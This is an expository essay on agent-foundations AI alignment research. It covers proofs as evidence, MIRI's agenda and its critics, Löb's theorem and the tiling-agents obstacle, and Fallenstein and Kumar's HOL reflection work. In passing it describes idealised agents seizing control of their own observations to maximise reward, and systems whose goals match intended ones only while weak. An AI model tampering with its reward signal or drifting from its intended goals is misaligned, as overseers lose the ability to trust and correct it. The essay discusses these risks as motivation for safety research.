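# Proved theorems as signs of progress in agent-theoretic AI alignment research

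## Agent foundations and why its researchers offer theorems as evidence

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who build them. Much of this research is experimental, with researchers training existing models, testing them and examining their internal workings. Agent foundations is a smaller branch that relies almost entirely on mathematics to study what reasoning, deciding and pursuing goals consist of. Its researchers hope people can use the answers to build safe AI.

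The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, shaped much of this branch. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They saw three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals people give it, specifying good goals, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought the first offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately. MIRI calls that work highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Its abstract questions include how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, what procedure it should use to make choices, how confident it should be about a mathematical statement that it has had no time to prove, and how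 it can reason about an agent more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein held that some of this theory has to exist before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system.

Agent foundations has no measure of progress like the error rate in image recognition, which engineers can show falling. One reason is that the systems of concern may not exist yet. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), a post that tries to explain the field to sceptics, rules out experiments on powerful agents because none exist and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Altair also holds that current AI models do not display the phenomenon the field studies. This claim is more disputable, and an anonymous commenter under the post challenged it. Humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can run cheap experiments on current models. The commenter asked why anyone should trust a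 theory of agency about the first powerful AI if it explains nothing about humans or current models.

The researchers also don't agree on what would count as success. Dovetail, a research group that Altair leads with Alfred Harwood, describes the field in *Pre-paradigmatic* as lacking an agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. According to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, the group's problems therefore lack well-defined success criteria, and part of each problem is to find definitions that other researchers will accept. Partial progress towards such a definition is hard to report.

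Outsiders have an even harder time. *How theory can help AI safety*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, concedes that nobody can easily say how papers in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write. When Dovetail (2025) advertised a ten-week fellowship for people ready to do graduate-level mathematics, it estimated that newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough concepts to see how they bear on the research problems. Few funders can spend that long on one grant application. Dovetail also warned that results tend to take longer than the ten weeks.

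A theorem avoids some of this, because a mathematician who thinks the whole worry about AI is mistaken can still check the proof line by line. Proofs also help researchers choose between research directions. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 that wants AI systems to do much of its alignment research, wrote in its founding announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for telling promising directions from unpromising ones. It also called its own future theories and proofs "toy", and granted that even a formal proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce. These remarks are compatible, as a small example shows.

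### A robot in three rooms

In a simple example, a robot moves among three rooms in a row, with A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right. It starts in B. At each step it tries to go left or right, but one time in ten its wheels slip and it stays where it is. The outer walls stop it, so if it tries to go right from C, it stays in C. It earns 3 points for each step that ends in C, 1 for each that ends in A, and none for each that ends in B. A run lasts ten steps.

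The rooms are states, the two moves are actions, the points are the robot's reward, and the odds of slipping give the transition probabilities. Together they make up a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of an environment in which an agent acts. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule for what the robot does in each situation, for example "go left in every room". An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected reward. Here "go right in every room" is optimal and earns about 29.7 points on average. It would earn 30 if the robot never slipped. "Go left in every room" earns about 9.9.

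A trained policy is the behaviour that a learning process actually produces. Suppose the robot starts by moving at random and then repeats whatever has earned points. If its first successful move takes it into A, it collects a point, pushes left again, collects another, and may never learn how many points C gives. Training has then produced the policy "go left", and anyone watching the points accumulate may well think it has worked. Learning methods that explore more would usually do better, but a trained policy need not be optimal.

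The theorem is that *no optimal policy ever takes the robot into room A*. The robot can enter A only from B. Moving from B to A gives it 1 point, while moving to C gives it 3, the most any step can give. A robot in C can stay there and keep getting 3 points per step, so a robot that goes to A can never make up the difference. At every moment in B, trying to go left is therefore strictly worse than trying to go right.

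Suppose the owner keeps a glass collection in A and wants to be sure the robot stays out. The theorem is correct and looks like a safety guarantee, but it applies only to optimal policies. The trained robot from the last example does not follow one, and it spends nearly the whole run among the glass. Even if the robot were optimal, the theorem would add little, because the owner could keep the robot out by shutting the door to A, which requires no proof.

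A proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions. The theorem's value for alignment depends on whether those definitions fit the systems people build and whether the result changes what anyone should do, and checking the proof does not answer either question.

Much more ambitious mathematics has the same gap. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a problem that Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964, in which a predictor sees one bit at a time from an unknown environment and must guess the bits that follow. The environment may be anything a computer program could generate, and simpler programs count as more likely. Marcus Hutter extended the problem in 2000 to agents that act as well as predict. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter used it to define a universal measure of intelligence, which is roughly how much reward an agent obtains across such environments.

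Soares and Fallenstein admire this work but think the definitions miss what matters for safety. In all three, the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world. And since the Legg–Hutter measure takes reward from what the agent observes, the agents with the best scores are likely to seize control of their own observations. The three-room MDP also leaves the robot's circuits out of the environment, so no policy can tamper with them, and no theorem about the MDP can show that a real robot might.

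Agent foundations researchers do not dispute this. Altair says that a theorem can be valid without reflecting anything in reality, and that the field is still working out which mathematical objects it should study. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Commenters disagreed about how much the gap should count against the work. The anonymous commenter under Altair's post thought it should count heavily, arguing that proofs about toy models lend an "unjustified appearance of rigor" to claims about real systems, and that people overrate abstract mathematics because they hear only about the part that later proved useful. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that many of the concepts science depends on came from reasoning ahead of the data, such as Turing machines, information theory, and Einstein's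 thought experiments about simultaneity. The first commenter answered that those ideas earned their standing afterwards, when scientists tested such ideas and threw out the ones that failed.

That answer is strong for the physics but weaker for Turing, whose 1936 paper, as Altair notes, probably did not depend on experiments. But Altair also grants that Archimedes could not have written the paper, because one needs some experience of computing machines to look for the right concept. Turing's case therefore shows that a definition can fit before anyone tests it, but not how to tell in advance which definitions will fit. Researchers have since proposed several tests for that.

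### Three kinds of result

Most theorems in agent foundations are constructions, impossibility results, or bounds and tendencies. Each can fail to matter in its own way.

A construction shows that something with certain properties exists, usually by describing it. For the three rooms, one could describe a learner that explores until it has seen both A and C, then settles in whichever gave the higher reward. *How theory can help AI safety* discusses proofs of concept and gives Turing's universal machine as an example, which showed that one computer, given the right input, can perform any calculation that another computer can. In agent foundations, the hoped-for result, according to the page, is a mathematical description of a corrigible system, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Engineers would then have a reason to build such a system. The weakness of a construction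 is that the thing it shows to exist may need more computation than anyone will ever have.

An impossibility result shows that nothing can have all the properties on some list. Suppose that one of the outer rooms holds the reward, the other destroys the robot, and the two look alike from B. Then no learner can be certain of reaching the reward unharmed, because its first successful move is a guess. Dovetail's example is chaos theory, which, together with weather observations, gives a strong reason not to attempt forecasts a month ahead. Such results can save people a lot of wasted effort, but they apply only when every assumption holds. If each door had a window, for example, the robot would not have to guess.

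Bounds and tendencies describe how much, how often or how fast something happens. A robot in B that tries *k* times to go right will slip every time with probability 1/10^*k*, so after three attempts the chance that it is still in B is one in a thousand. Dovetail expects its own research to yield mostly results like this, for instance that under reasonable assumptions the probability of some outcome shrinks exponentially, rather than direct calculations like Newton's for the tides. It compares this to programming, where people avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size but seldom need to calculate that time in seconds.

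However, a bound may hold only in the limit, or only for learners that nobody uses. Resolution acknowledges this. It defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some algorithms in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, but not for neural networks. Rather than supply them for neural networks, Resolution plans to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training and then push actual training practice closer to those assumptions, accepting that the match may never be exact. This is a different way to close the gap between definition and machine because it changes the machine, so it depends on AI developers being willing to change how they train.

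### Who does the work

MIRI is no longer the centre of agent foundations research. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and it now focuses on warning the public and policymakers about the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and carry on as independent researchers.

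The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a December 2025 survey of the field, lists some of what independent researchers and small groups produced that year, including work by Garrabrant and colleagues on causality between levels of abstraction, by Sam Eisenstat on a theory of concepts, and by Abram Demski on "tiling agents", which can modify themselves without losing their goals. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter formalised some of the ways in which Hutter's ideal agent fails once it is part of its environment, the same difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein had raised. Few people do this work, and the survey estimates that tiling agents have between one and ten full-time researchers.

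It counts three for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents broad enough to cover both humans and the AI systems people want. Vanessa Kosoy leads that research at a group called CORAL and is writing a doctorate on the same material at the Technion in Israel. Two papers followed, in April and June 2025.

Dovetail has a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. The group describes its research as purely mathematical and involving no machine learning as such. It adds that the resulting theorems "should apply to ML systems", which is an expectation rather than a demonstrated result. The group was still recruiting in 2026, with a deadline of 17 May in its listing *Research Fellowship (2026)*. According to Dovetail's programme of talks, one recent fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, worked on extending a theorem about world models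 to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

Academic philosophers also contribute, mainly on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. The *Shallow review* lists 2025 papers on this by Elliott Thornley and Sven Neth.

Resolution is a much larger effort. It began as Sequent, whose launch Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* on 15 June 2026. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* suggests that it will not be short of money. Agent foundations is only one of its listed interests, under game theory, and Resolution expects that some of the field's deeper ideas can be used on top of existing language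 models.

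## The argument that theory must come before engineering

MIRI's researchers studied abstract questions rather than the AI systems of their day because they thought nobody could build a safe smarter-than-human system without first understanding how such a system should reason. If they were right, a theorem about ideal reasoning could count as progress long before engineers could use it.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to pin the argument down. Dewey and others there spent more than 100 hours on it, but their detailed versions neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views. Dewey fell back on a simpler case, which runs roughly like this:

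1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and many plausible systems will at some point become so capable that people can no longer step in.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need that account before they build the system.

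In the comments, Nate Soares of MIRI called the middle of this a decent summary but corrected it. He worried about choices that look small early on but make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a choice made in the C programming language in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length in front. That choice still causes many security holes. He didn't think that every small bug would bring disaster, or that code had to be provably safe before anyone ran it.

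Soares also expected developers to notice most serious flaws. He thought a careful team would most likely fail because its system didn't work, or because the team could see that the system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. This makes the argument easier to believe, since small errors no longer have to be fatal, but it also makes experiments more useful. Developers can study a problem they can see, so the case for theory now depends on the claim that they would start studying it too late.

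Dewey had thought theory was valuable mainly as protection against problems that nobody can foresee. Soares said that MIRI often had foreseeable kinds of failure in mind. But he named no failure when he explained why MIRI studied logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that take too much computation to work out. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the world will face such uncertainty, so people should understand it. Dewey found this confusing and asked for examples. MIRI's side replied that it does expect certain failures, such as a system whose target matches the intended one only while the system is weak, but that there is usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure. That is normal in basic research, and it means that nobody can judge a theorem by asking which accident it would prevent.

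### Problems that unlimited computing power would not solve

MIRI (2015) had already explained, in a post by Soares, that it looked for missing theory by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. For example, Soares argued that even with a computer the size of Jupiter and some robotic factories, nobody knows how to write a program that pursues the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible.

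People know, at least in principle, how to write programs that could do some tasks given unlimited computing time. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could work like Hutter's ideal agent, treating every computer program up to some length as a theory of the box and giving the answers that the theories consistent with its observations predict will score best. It would use only the theories' predictions, without examining their internal structure. A program for making diamonds would have to examine that structure, because it must find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

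Soares inferred that some basic concepts are missing and that they will matter whatever design the first powerful AI has. A commenter on MIRI's research agenda doubted that there were any such concepts to find, suggesting that human intelligence might be a changing collection of rules of thumb with no ideal procedure behind them. Soares replied that the problem is strictly easier with unlimited computing power, and that even in that case he had seen no solution that would reliably work.

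That reply is good evidence that people lack understanding, but it doesn't show that they can't build a mind without it. Evolution produced human minds without a designer, and deep learning finds programs that no programmer wrote. Soares accepted the point about evolution but thought that a mind produced in a similar way would be very hard to align, so the argument again depends on its claim about mistakes.

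To show that testing might miss such mistakes, MIRI cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead of the capacitors that human designers rely on, one solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio reception. The experiment is a good warning about simulations, although the trick was discovered on real hardware.

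### Did theory come first?

Much of the argument's appeal comes from history, and MIRI's first example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax, partly because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. Poe was right about the hoax, but in 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess. Soares argued that someone with only Poe's concepts would not have been ready to write a practical chess program.

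*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a method for perfect play in one short passage. A machine would list every move, every reply and so on until each line of play ended in a win, a draw or a loss. It would then work backwards, assuming that both players always choose what is best for them. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120. A machine that examined a million lines per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

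Shannon called perfect play "quite impractical" and spent most of his effort on playing tolerably well. His program looks a few moves ahead and gives each resulting position a score *f*, which counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with adjustments for things like weak pawns. Looking one move and one reply ahead, it picks the move *M* that achieves

max over *M* of (min over replies *R* of *f*(position after *M* and *R*)).

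Shannon based the scores on experience. He described the principles behind them as "generalizations from empirical evidence of numerous games", and took the figure of 30 legal moves from a count of master games. Game-playing machines also existed before his paper. By 1914 Torres y Quevedo had built one that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, and another machine already played the matchstick game Nim perfectly. Engineers were also building the general-purpose computers that Shannon had in mind.

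Theory did come before good chess programs, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion nearly half a century after Shannon's paper, still relied on the idea of searching a tree of moves. But Shannon had a great deal of practice to draw on. He also picked chess partly because its rules and goal are sharply defined, an advantage that agent foundations doesn't have.

Turing's theory of computation is a better example, since his 1936 paper preceded electronic computers. Altair claimed that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters on Altair's post, gjm and dsj, questioned this account of his motive. As dsj recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography, Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide mathematical statements. Altair replied that the claim was only an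 impression.

The people who built the first computers seem to have had little need for Turing's theory. Groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania began their projects knowing nothing of his work. Haigh (2013), in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer*, reports that few people in the 1940s understood how it applied to real machines. John von Neumann, whose 1945 design shaped most later computers, did understand it. In lectures from that year he explained Turing's universal machine clearly, then warned that the comparison with a real computer fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer.

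Historians disagree about how much von Neumann's design owed to Turing. Jack Copeland credits Turing with the fundamental idea, while others find no important feature of the design that von Neumann could have got only from Turing's 1936 paper. Practical experience also mattered to both men. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, each learned from wartime work what fast digital electronics could do.

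Turing's theory came first, but the history doesn't show that the builders of early computers had to wait for it. A defender of MIRI could answer that early computers failed harmlessly, so their builders could safely use trial and error. That is a fair answer, but it depends on the danger of AI rather than on the history of computing.

Altair also notes that people invented the first Turing-complete programming languages, which can express any computation, before they built computers that could carry out any computation. The post doesn't name a language. If Altair means the notations that Alonzo Church and Turing devised in the 1930s, this is the same example again. If Altair means Plankalkül, the German engineer Konrad Zuse had already built programmable machines when he designed it in the 1940s. Altair's other example, the theory of quantum computing, did come long before the devices, but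 it drew on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades.

Probability theory, which MIRI considers a particularly good analogy, doesn't quite fit the claim that theory must come first. Gamblers and insurers had been calculating odds for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its modern axioms in the 1930s, though the axioms were still very useful.

### The rocket dialogue

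MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue that MIRI published. It is set in an imaginary history in which people have aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the plane at it and steering. Beth, who works at a mathematical institute with the same initials as MIRI, thinks the chance of that working is roughly zero.

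Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever, which they call the "tiling positions" problem. They also want to calculate positions from changing accelerations, a problem they call "logical undiscreteness". A modern reader recognises these as orbits and calculus, and the names echo MIRI's work on tiling agents and logical uncertainty.

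Alfonso keeps asking what cannons have to do with spaceplanes. Beth replies that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She thinks that if a theorem shows a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might add steering jets and get there in practice, though the proof wouldn't guarantee a landing. She also values precision because it lets people find each other's mistakes. When a design is vague, its designer can dismiss any objection by saying the rocket won't behave that way.

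The story is a good explanation of what a proof about a simplified model is for. It is weaker as evidence that AI alignment needs such proofs, because the reader already knows that gravity and calculus are the right tools. Beth doesn't know this, and she admits that the cannonball problem may turn out not to matter. Even in the story, theory draws on practice. Beth uses cannons because people have been plotting the paths of cannonballs since the sixteenth century and the mathematics already exists.

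### Dewey's doubts

Dewey accepted much of the argument. He agreed that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless some description of what it was doing gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

Dewey understood HRAD as aiming for complete sets of axioms for particular aspects of reasoning. His main objection was that he had found no case where anyone had used such axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. The closest existing work was Solomonoff's ideal predictor and AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and neither seemed to have helped with real systems in this way. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this was a much weaker argument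 for HRAD than the one MIRI made.

Dewey also suspected that any practical system could only approximate the axioms, and might lose the properties that made them attractive. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor and still learn nothing about how the network works or where it will fail. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at perhaps 25%. He also worried that few AI researchers championed the work, an impression that Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI papers had strengthened. Given these doubts, he estimated a chance of about 20% that mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, assuming that little other alignment research took place.

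Taking other research into account lowered that to about 10%. Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from the researcher Paul Christiano. Such a system would need only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't want it to kill them, and it could then ask questions and improve. If a lack of theory left dangerous gaps, Dewey thought that weaker systems would probably reveal some of them first, though he granted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems. One commenter found the comparison premature, because far fewer people had looked for flaws in Christiano's approach than in MIRI's.

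Soares thought the objection about axioms was reasonable in general. He suggested that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a better example of useful theory. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but engineers use probability theory to choose methods and predict where they will fail. For instance, a learner that gives a possibility a prior probability of zero can never learn that it is true. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in similar ways.

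This is a more modest goal than the one Dewey had criticised, since a theory can supply useful tools without describing a whole system. Another commenter gave the example of temporal logic, a formal language for stating software requirements such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it". It doesn't describe most of a program, but it helps engineers with the difficult part where several processes share data. Still, probability and temporal logic have both proved useful on real problems, and a theory of logical uncertainty would have to do the same. Dewey suggested that it might start with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which has to estimate the results of calculations that would take too much computation to finish. Perhaps the theory could explain how such programs fail.

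Dewey said much of his confidence in HRAD's applicability came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017. The strongest systems since then have been neural networks that learn largely from human text and feedback. By his reasoning, that part of his confidence should have shrunk.

### Working without experiments

Dewey wanted to see theory at work on real systems. Altair, writing in 2025, finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would help, and compares the request to asking "why I haven't soldered up a prototype". Chemists needed experiments because everyday observation leaves too many possible theories of matter open. Altair thinks agents are different because decades of ordinary life and intensive discussion among researchers provide enough information about them, and the hard part is understanding it.

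The anonymous critic who replied at length thought this assumed too much. Computation has a compact and elegant theory, but it may be unusual in that, and agency may not have one. On the critic's point about selective memory, aysja added in Altair's comment thread that the few successes account for a very large share of scientific progress. That seems a good reason to support some theoretical work, but it doesn't help in choosing which.

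The critic also quoted an old remark by the researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had said that early astronomers who insisted on simple mathematical laws were on the right track, but that someone who took the same attitude to happiness or successful start-ups might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. Ngo then replied in the thread that he had changed his mind and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

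Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics that is very hard to test. He argued that both fields choose subjects they can't study by experiment, and that agent foundations, unlike early computer science, doesn't even have the prospect of experiments later. Altair called this a misconception. He said the goal is a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked to see those predictions.

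Cole Wyeth predicted that language models, without further training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's mixture of all computable environments, and an experiment apparently confirmed this. This is the kind of connection to real systems that Dewey had looked for, though Wyeth himself called it very loose. Predicting that a model will do well also doesn't find or fix a fault in it.

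Part of the critic's complaint that Altair was ignoring humans and current models was that people behave like agents in only some ways, and AI systems may do the same. The most important question in the field might be which parts of their behaviour a theory of agents captures, and the critic thought answering it required data. The critic also quoted Soares, who has written that the first minds humanity makes will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Such a mind might also fit a theory of agents only in part.

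Altair's reply narrowed the disagreement by explaining that the post wasn't meant to rule out all contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match the world, and intends to look for concrete ways to apply a theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years of work, Altair didn't yet have such a theory, and getting one might take a few more years. This is a reasonable defence of someone who is still looking for the right definitions. A finished theorem should still be useful, and Altair doesn't suggest otherwise.

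### What the argument would establish

If the premises hold, some people should do foundational work, and they should start early because nobody knows how long it will take. The argument doesn't establish how many people are needed. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair thinks one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down, but works on theory because of a personal talent for it.

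The argument also can't show that a particular theorem belongs to the foundation that engineers will need. Some early calculations at Beth's institute assumed that rockets move in straight lines. They were somewhat useful, since they suggested that a rocket pointed at the Moon would miss it. But her colleagues could have spent decades proving correct theorems about straight-line rockets without discovering an orbit, while truthfully telling Alfonso that nobody would reach the Moon without better theory.

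## Reflective stability: can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

MIRI's researchers thought some gaps would remain even with unlimited computing power, including one about AI systems that build other AI systems. Instead of designing a superintelligent system directly, people may build a less capable one that rewrites itself or designs a successor. The result then depends on how well the first system judges the second. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the first system can't work out everything its successor would do, because a successor that predictable would not be any smarter. It has to judge the successor's way of reasoning in general. They called this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

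An agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason to abandon its goals or way of reasoning when it examines itself or designs a successor. Researchers also say that the agent's properties "tile", like a repeating pattern on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description by Abram Demski, defines a set of properties as tiling if, whenever predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. If some safety property tiles, an agent that starts with it can rewrite itself many times and still have it.

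The best-known early result on this question was discouraging. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action will achieve its goal, and such an agent cannot approve a successor that follows the same rule. They called this the Löbian obstacle because it comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

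### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that includes basic arithmetic. Numbers can stand for sentences and proofs, so T can express statements about what it proves. The formula □φ expresses "T proves φ" in the language of T, while T ⊢ φ means that T does prove φ.

Anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that whatever T proves is true, so one might expect T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem says that T can do this only for sentences that it already proves outright:

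if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Suppose φ is "0 = 1". If T could prove the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. This special case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The proof constructs a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

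1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, □ψ → φ.
2. T can verify its own proofs, so if it proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. Together with step 1, this means that T proves φ.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Adding the assumption that □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. By steps 1 and 2, T proves φ.

### Why the agent rejects its own twin

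Suppose an agent has a goal G, for instance that nobody ever breaks the glass in room A. It takes an action *b* only after it finds a proof in T that *b* leads to G. It is considering whether to build a second agent with the same goal, the same T and the same rule.

Building the second agent is itself an action, so the first agent needs a proof in T that whatever the second one does will lead to G. It can read the second agent's code. From the code it can prove that the second agent will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* leads to G. That seems to be nearly enough. The only missing step is from "T proves that *b* leads to G" to "*b* leads to G", or in symbols

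□(*b* → G) → (*b* → G).

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves *b* → G. The first agent would therefore have to check in advance each action the second might take, which is impossible if the second agent is smarter than the first.

Adding the missing trust as an axiom lets an agent approve only successors with weaker theories than its own, even if it wants to improve its reasoning. Call the original theory T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but not one that uses T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well. Repeating the step gives T₂, T₃ and so on, and an agent that starts with T*ₙ* can have a line of *n* successors, each with a weaker theory than its builder's. The last one uses T₀ and can't approve a successor that uses T₀.

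*A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that the strongest of the other repairs make the agent's theory inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent that has to press a button someday could put it off forever, because each day it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to press it.

Early work had some successes. According to the mathematician Nik Weaver, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, also considered letting an agent's successor think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. MIRI similarly tried letting an agent improve only certain components,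 but Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, wrote that this quickly turned out not to help.

### Parametric polymorphism and the HOL proof system

Benya Fallenstein of MIRI proposed parametric polymorphism to avoid the chain of weakening theories. Each agent in that chain uses a theory with a particular number. Fallenstein's agents instead reason about a level *t* with no fixed value, so predecessor and successor can use the same rule.

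*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a version of this called model polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). It uses the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update has to keep the same replacement mechanism, engineers need to verify that mechanism only once. The difficulty arises when an update is allowed to change the mechanism too.

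Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that system *v*, along with any updated versions it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. Fallenstein and Kumar want to show that this holds for the original system and every *t*. They get the extra trust they need from set theory, by assuming that certain enormous infinite sets exist. The size of such a set is called a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Ordinary set theory can't prove that there are any, but if there is one, then everything HOL proves is true. Let L(*t*) be the assumption that there are *t* of them, each larger than the last. The operating system installs an update *v* only if it comes with a proof in HOL of

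for every *t*, if L(*t*) then Safe(*t*, *v*).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves that whenever such a proof exists, L(*t* + 1) implies Safe(*t*, *v*). So the original system needs an assumption one level higher than the one in the proof it accepts. But it also has to be safe for one more update, because installing *v* uses one up. These two differences cancel, so the original system satisfies the same condition it imposes on its updates. Each update can impose this condition on the next without using a weaker rule.

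Someone who wants a guarantee for any number of updates must still accept L(*t*) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this condition would follow from the existence of an even larger infinity called a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists quite often assume. The method also needs a goal that makes sense for a limited number of updates, such as "never overwrite this file" rather than "press the button eventually".

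The theorem prover Milawa had already avoided the problem by using a weaker requirement. Users can replace its proof checker if they prove that the new checker accepts only what the old one could prove. The old system never has to prove that its own theorems are true. The new checker may be faster, but it can't prove anything more. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped that their approach would allow a new checker to prove more, provided that what it proved was true.

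Fallenstein and Kumar produced working software, with around 1,800 lines of code to build the models and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, but they did not build the self-replacing operating system. In *New paper (2015)*, MIRI reported that the implementation had run into difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory, the most important caused by HOL's use of variables that stand for types. Finding such difficulties is a good reason to implement these ideas. A year later, Soares said the next stage was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development, and an outside reviewer noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real case of self-updating software.

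Soares also said that MIRI wanted to encourage people who verify software to develop tools for systems that change themselves, and that it had no plan to build AI systems out of theorem provers. By that standard, whether those people adopt the method matters more than whether future AI reasons in HOL.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano developed another approach, in which agents predict one another instead of proving things about one another. It relies on a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

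Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then does the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a reflective oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program is equally likely to output 1 or 0, so the oracle has made no mistake.

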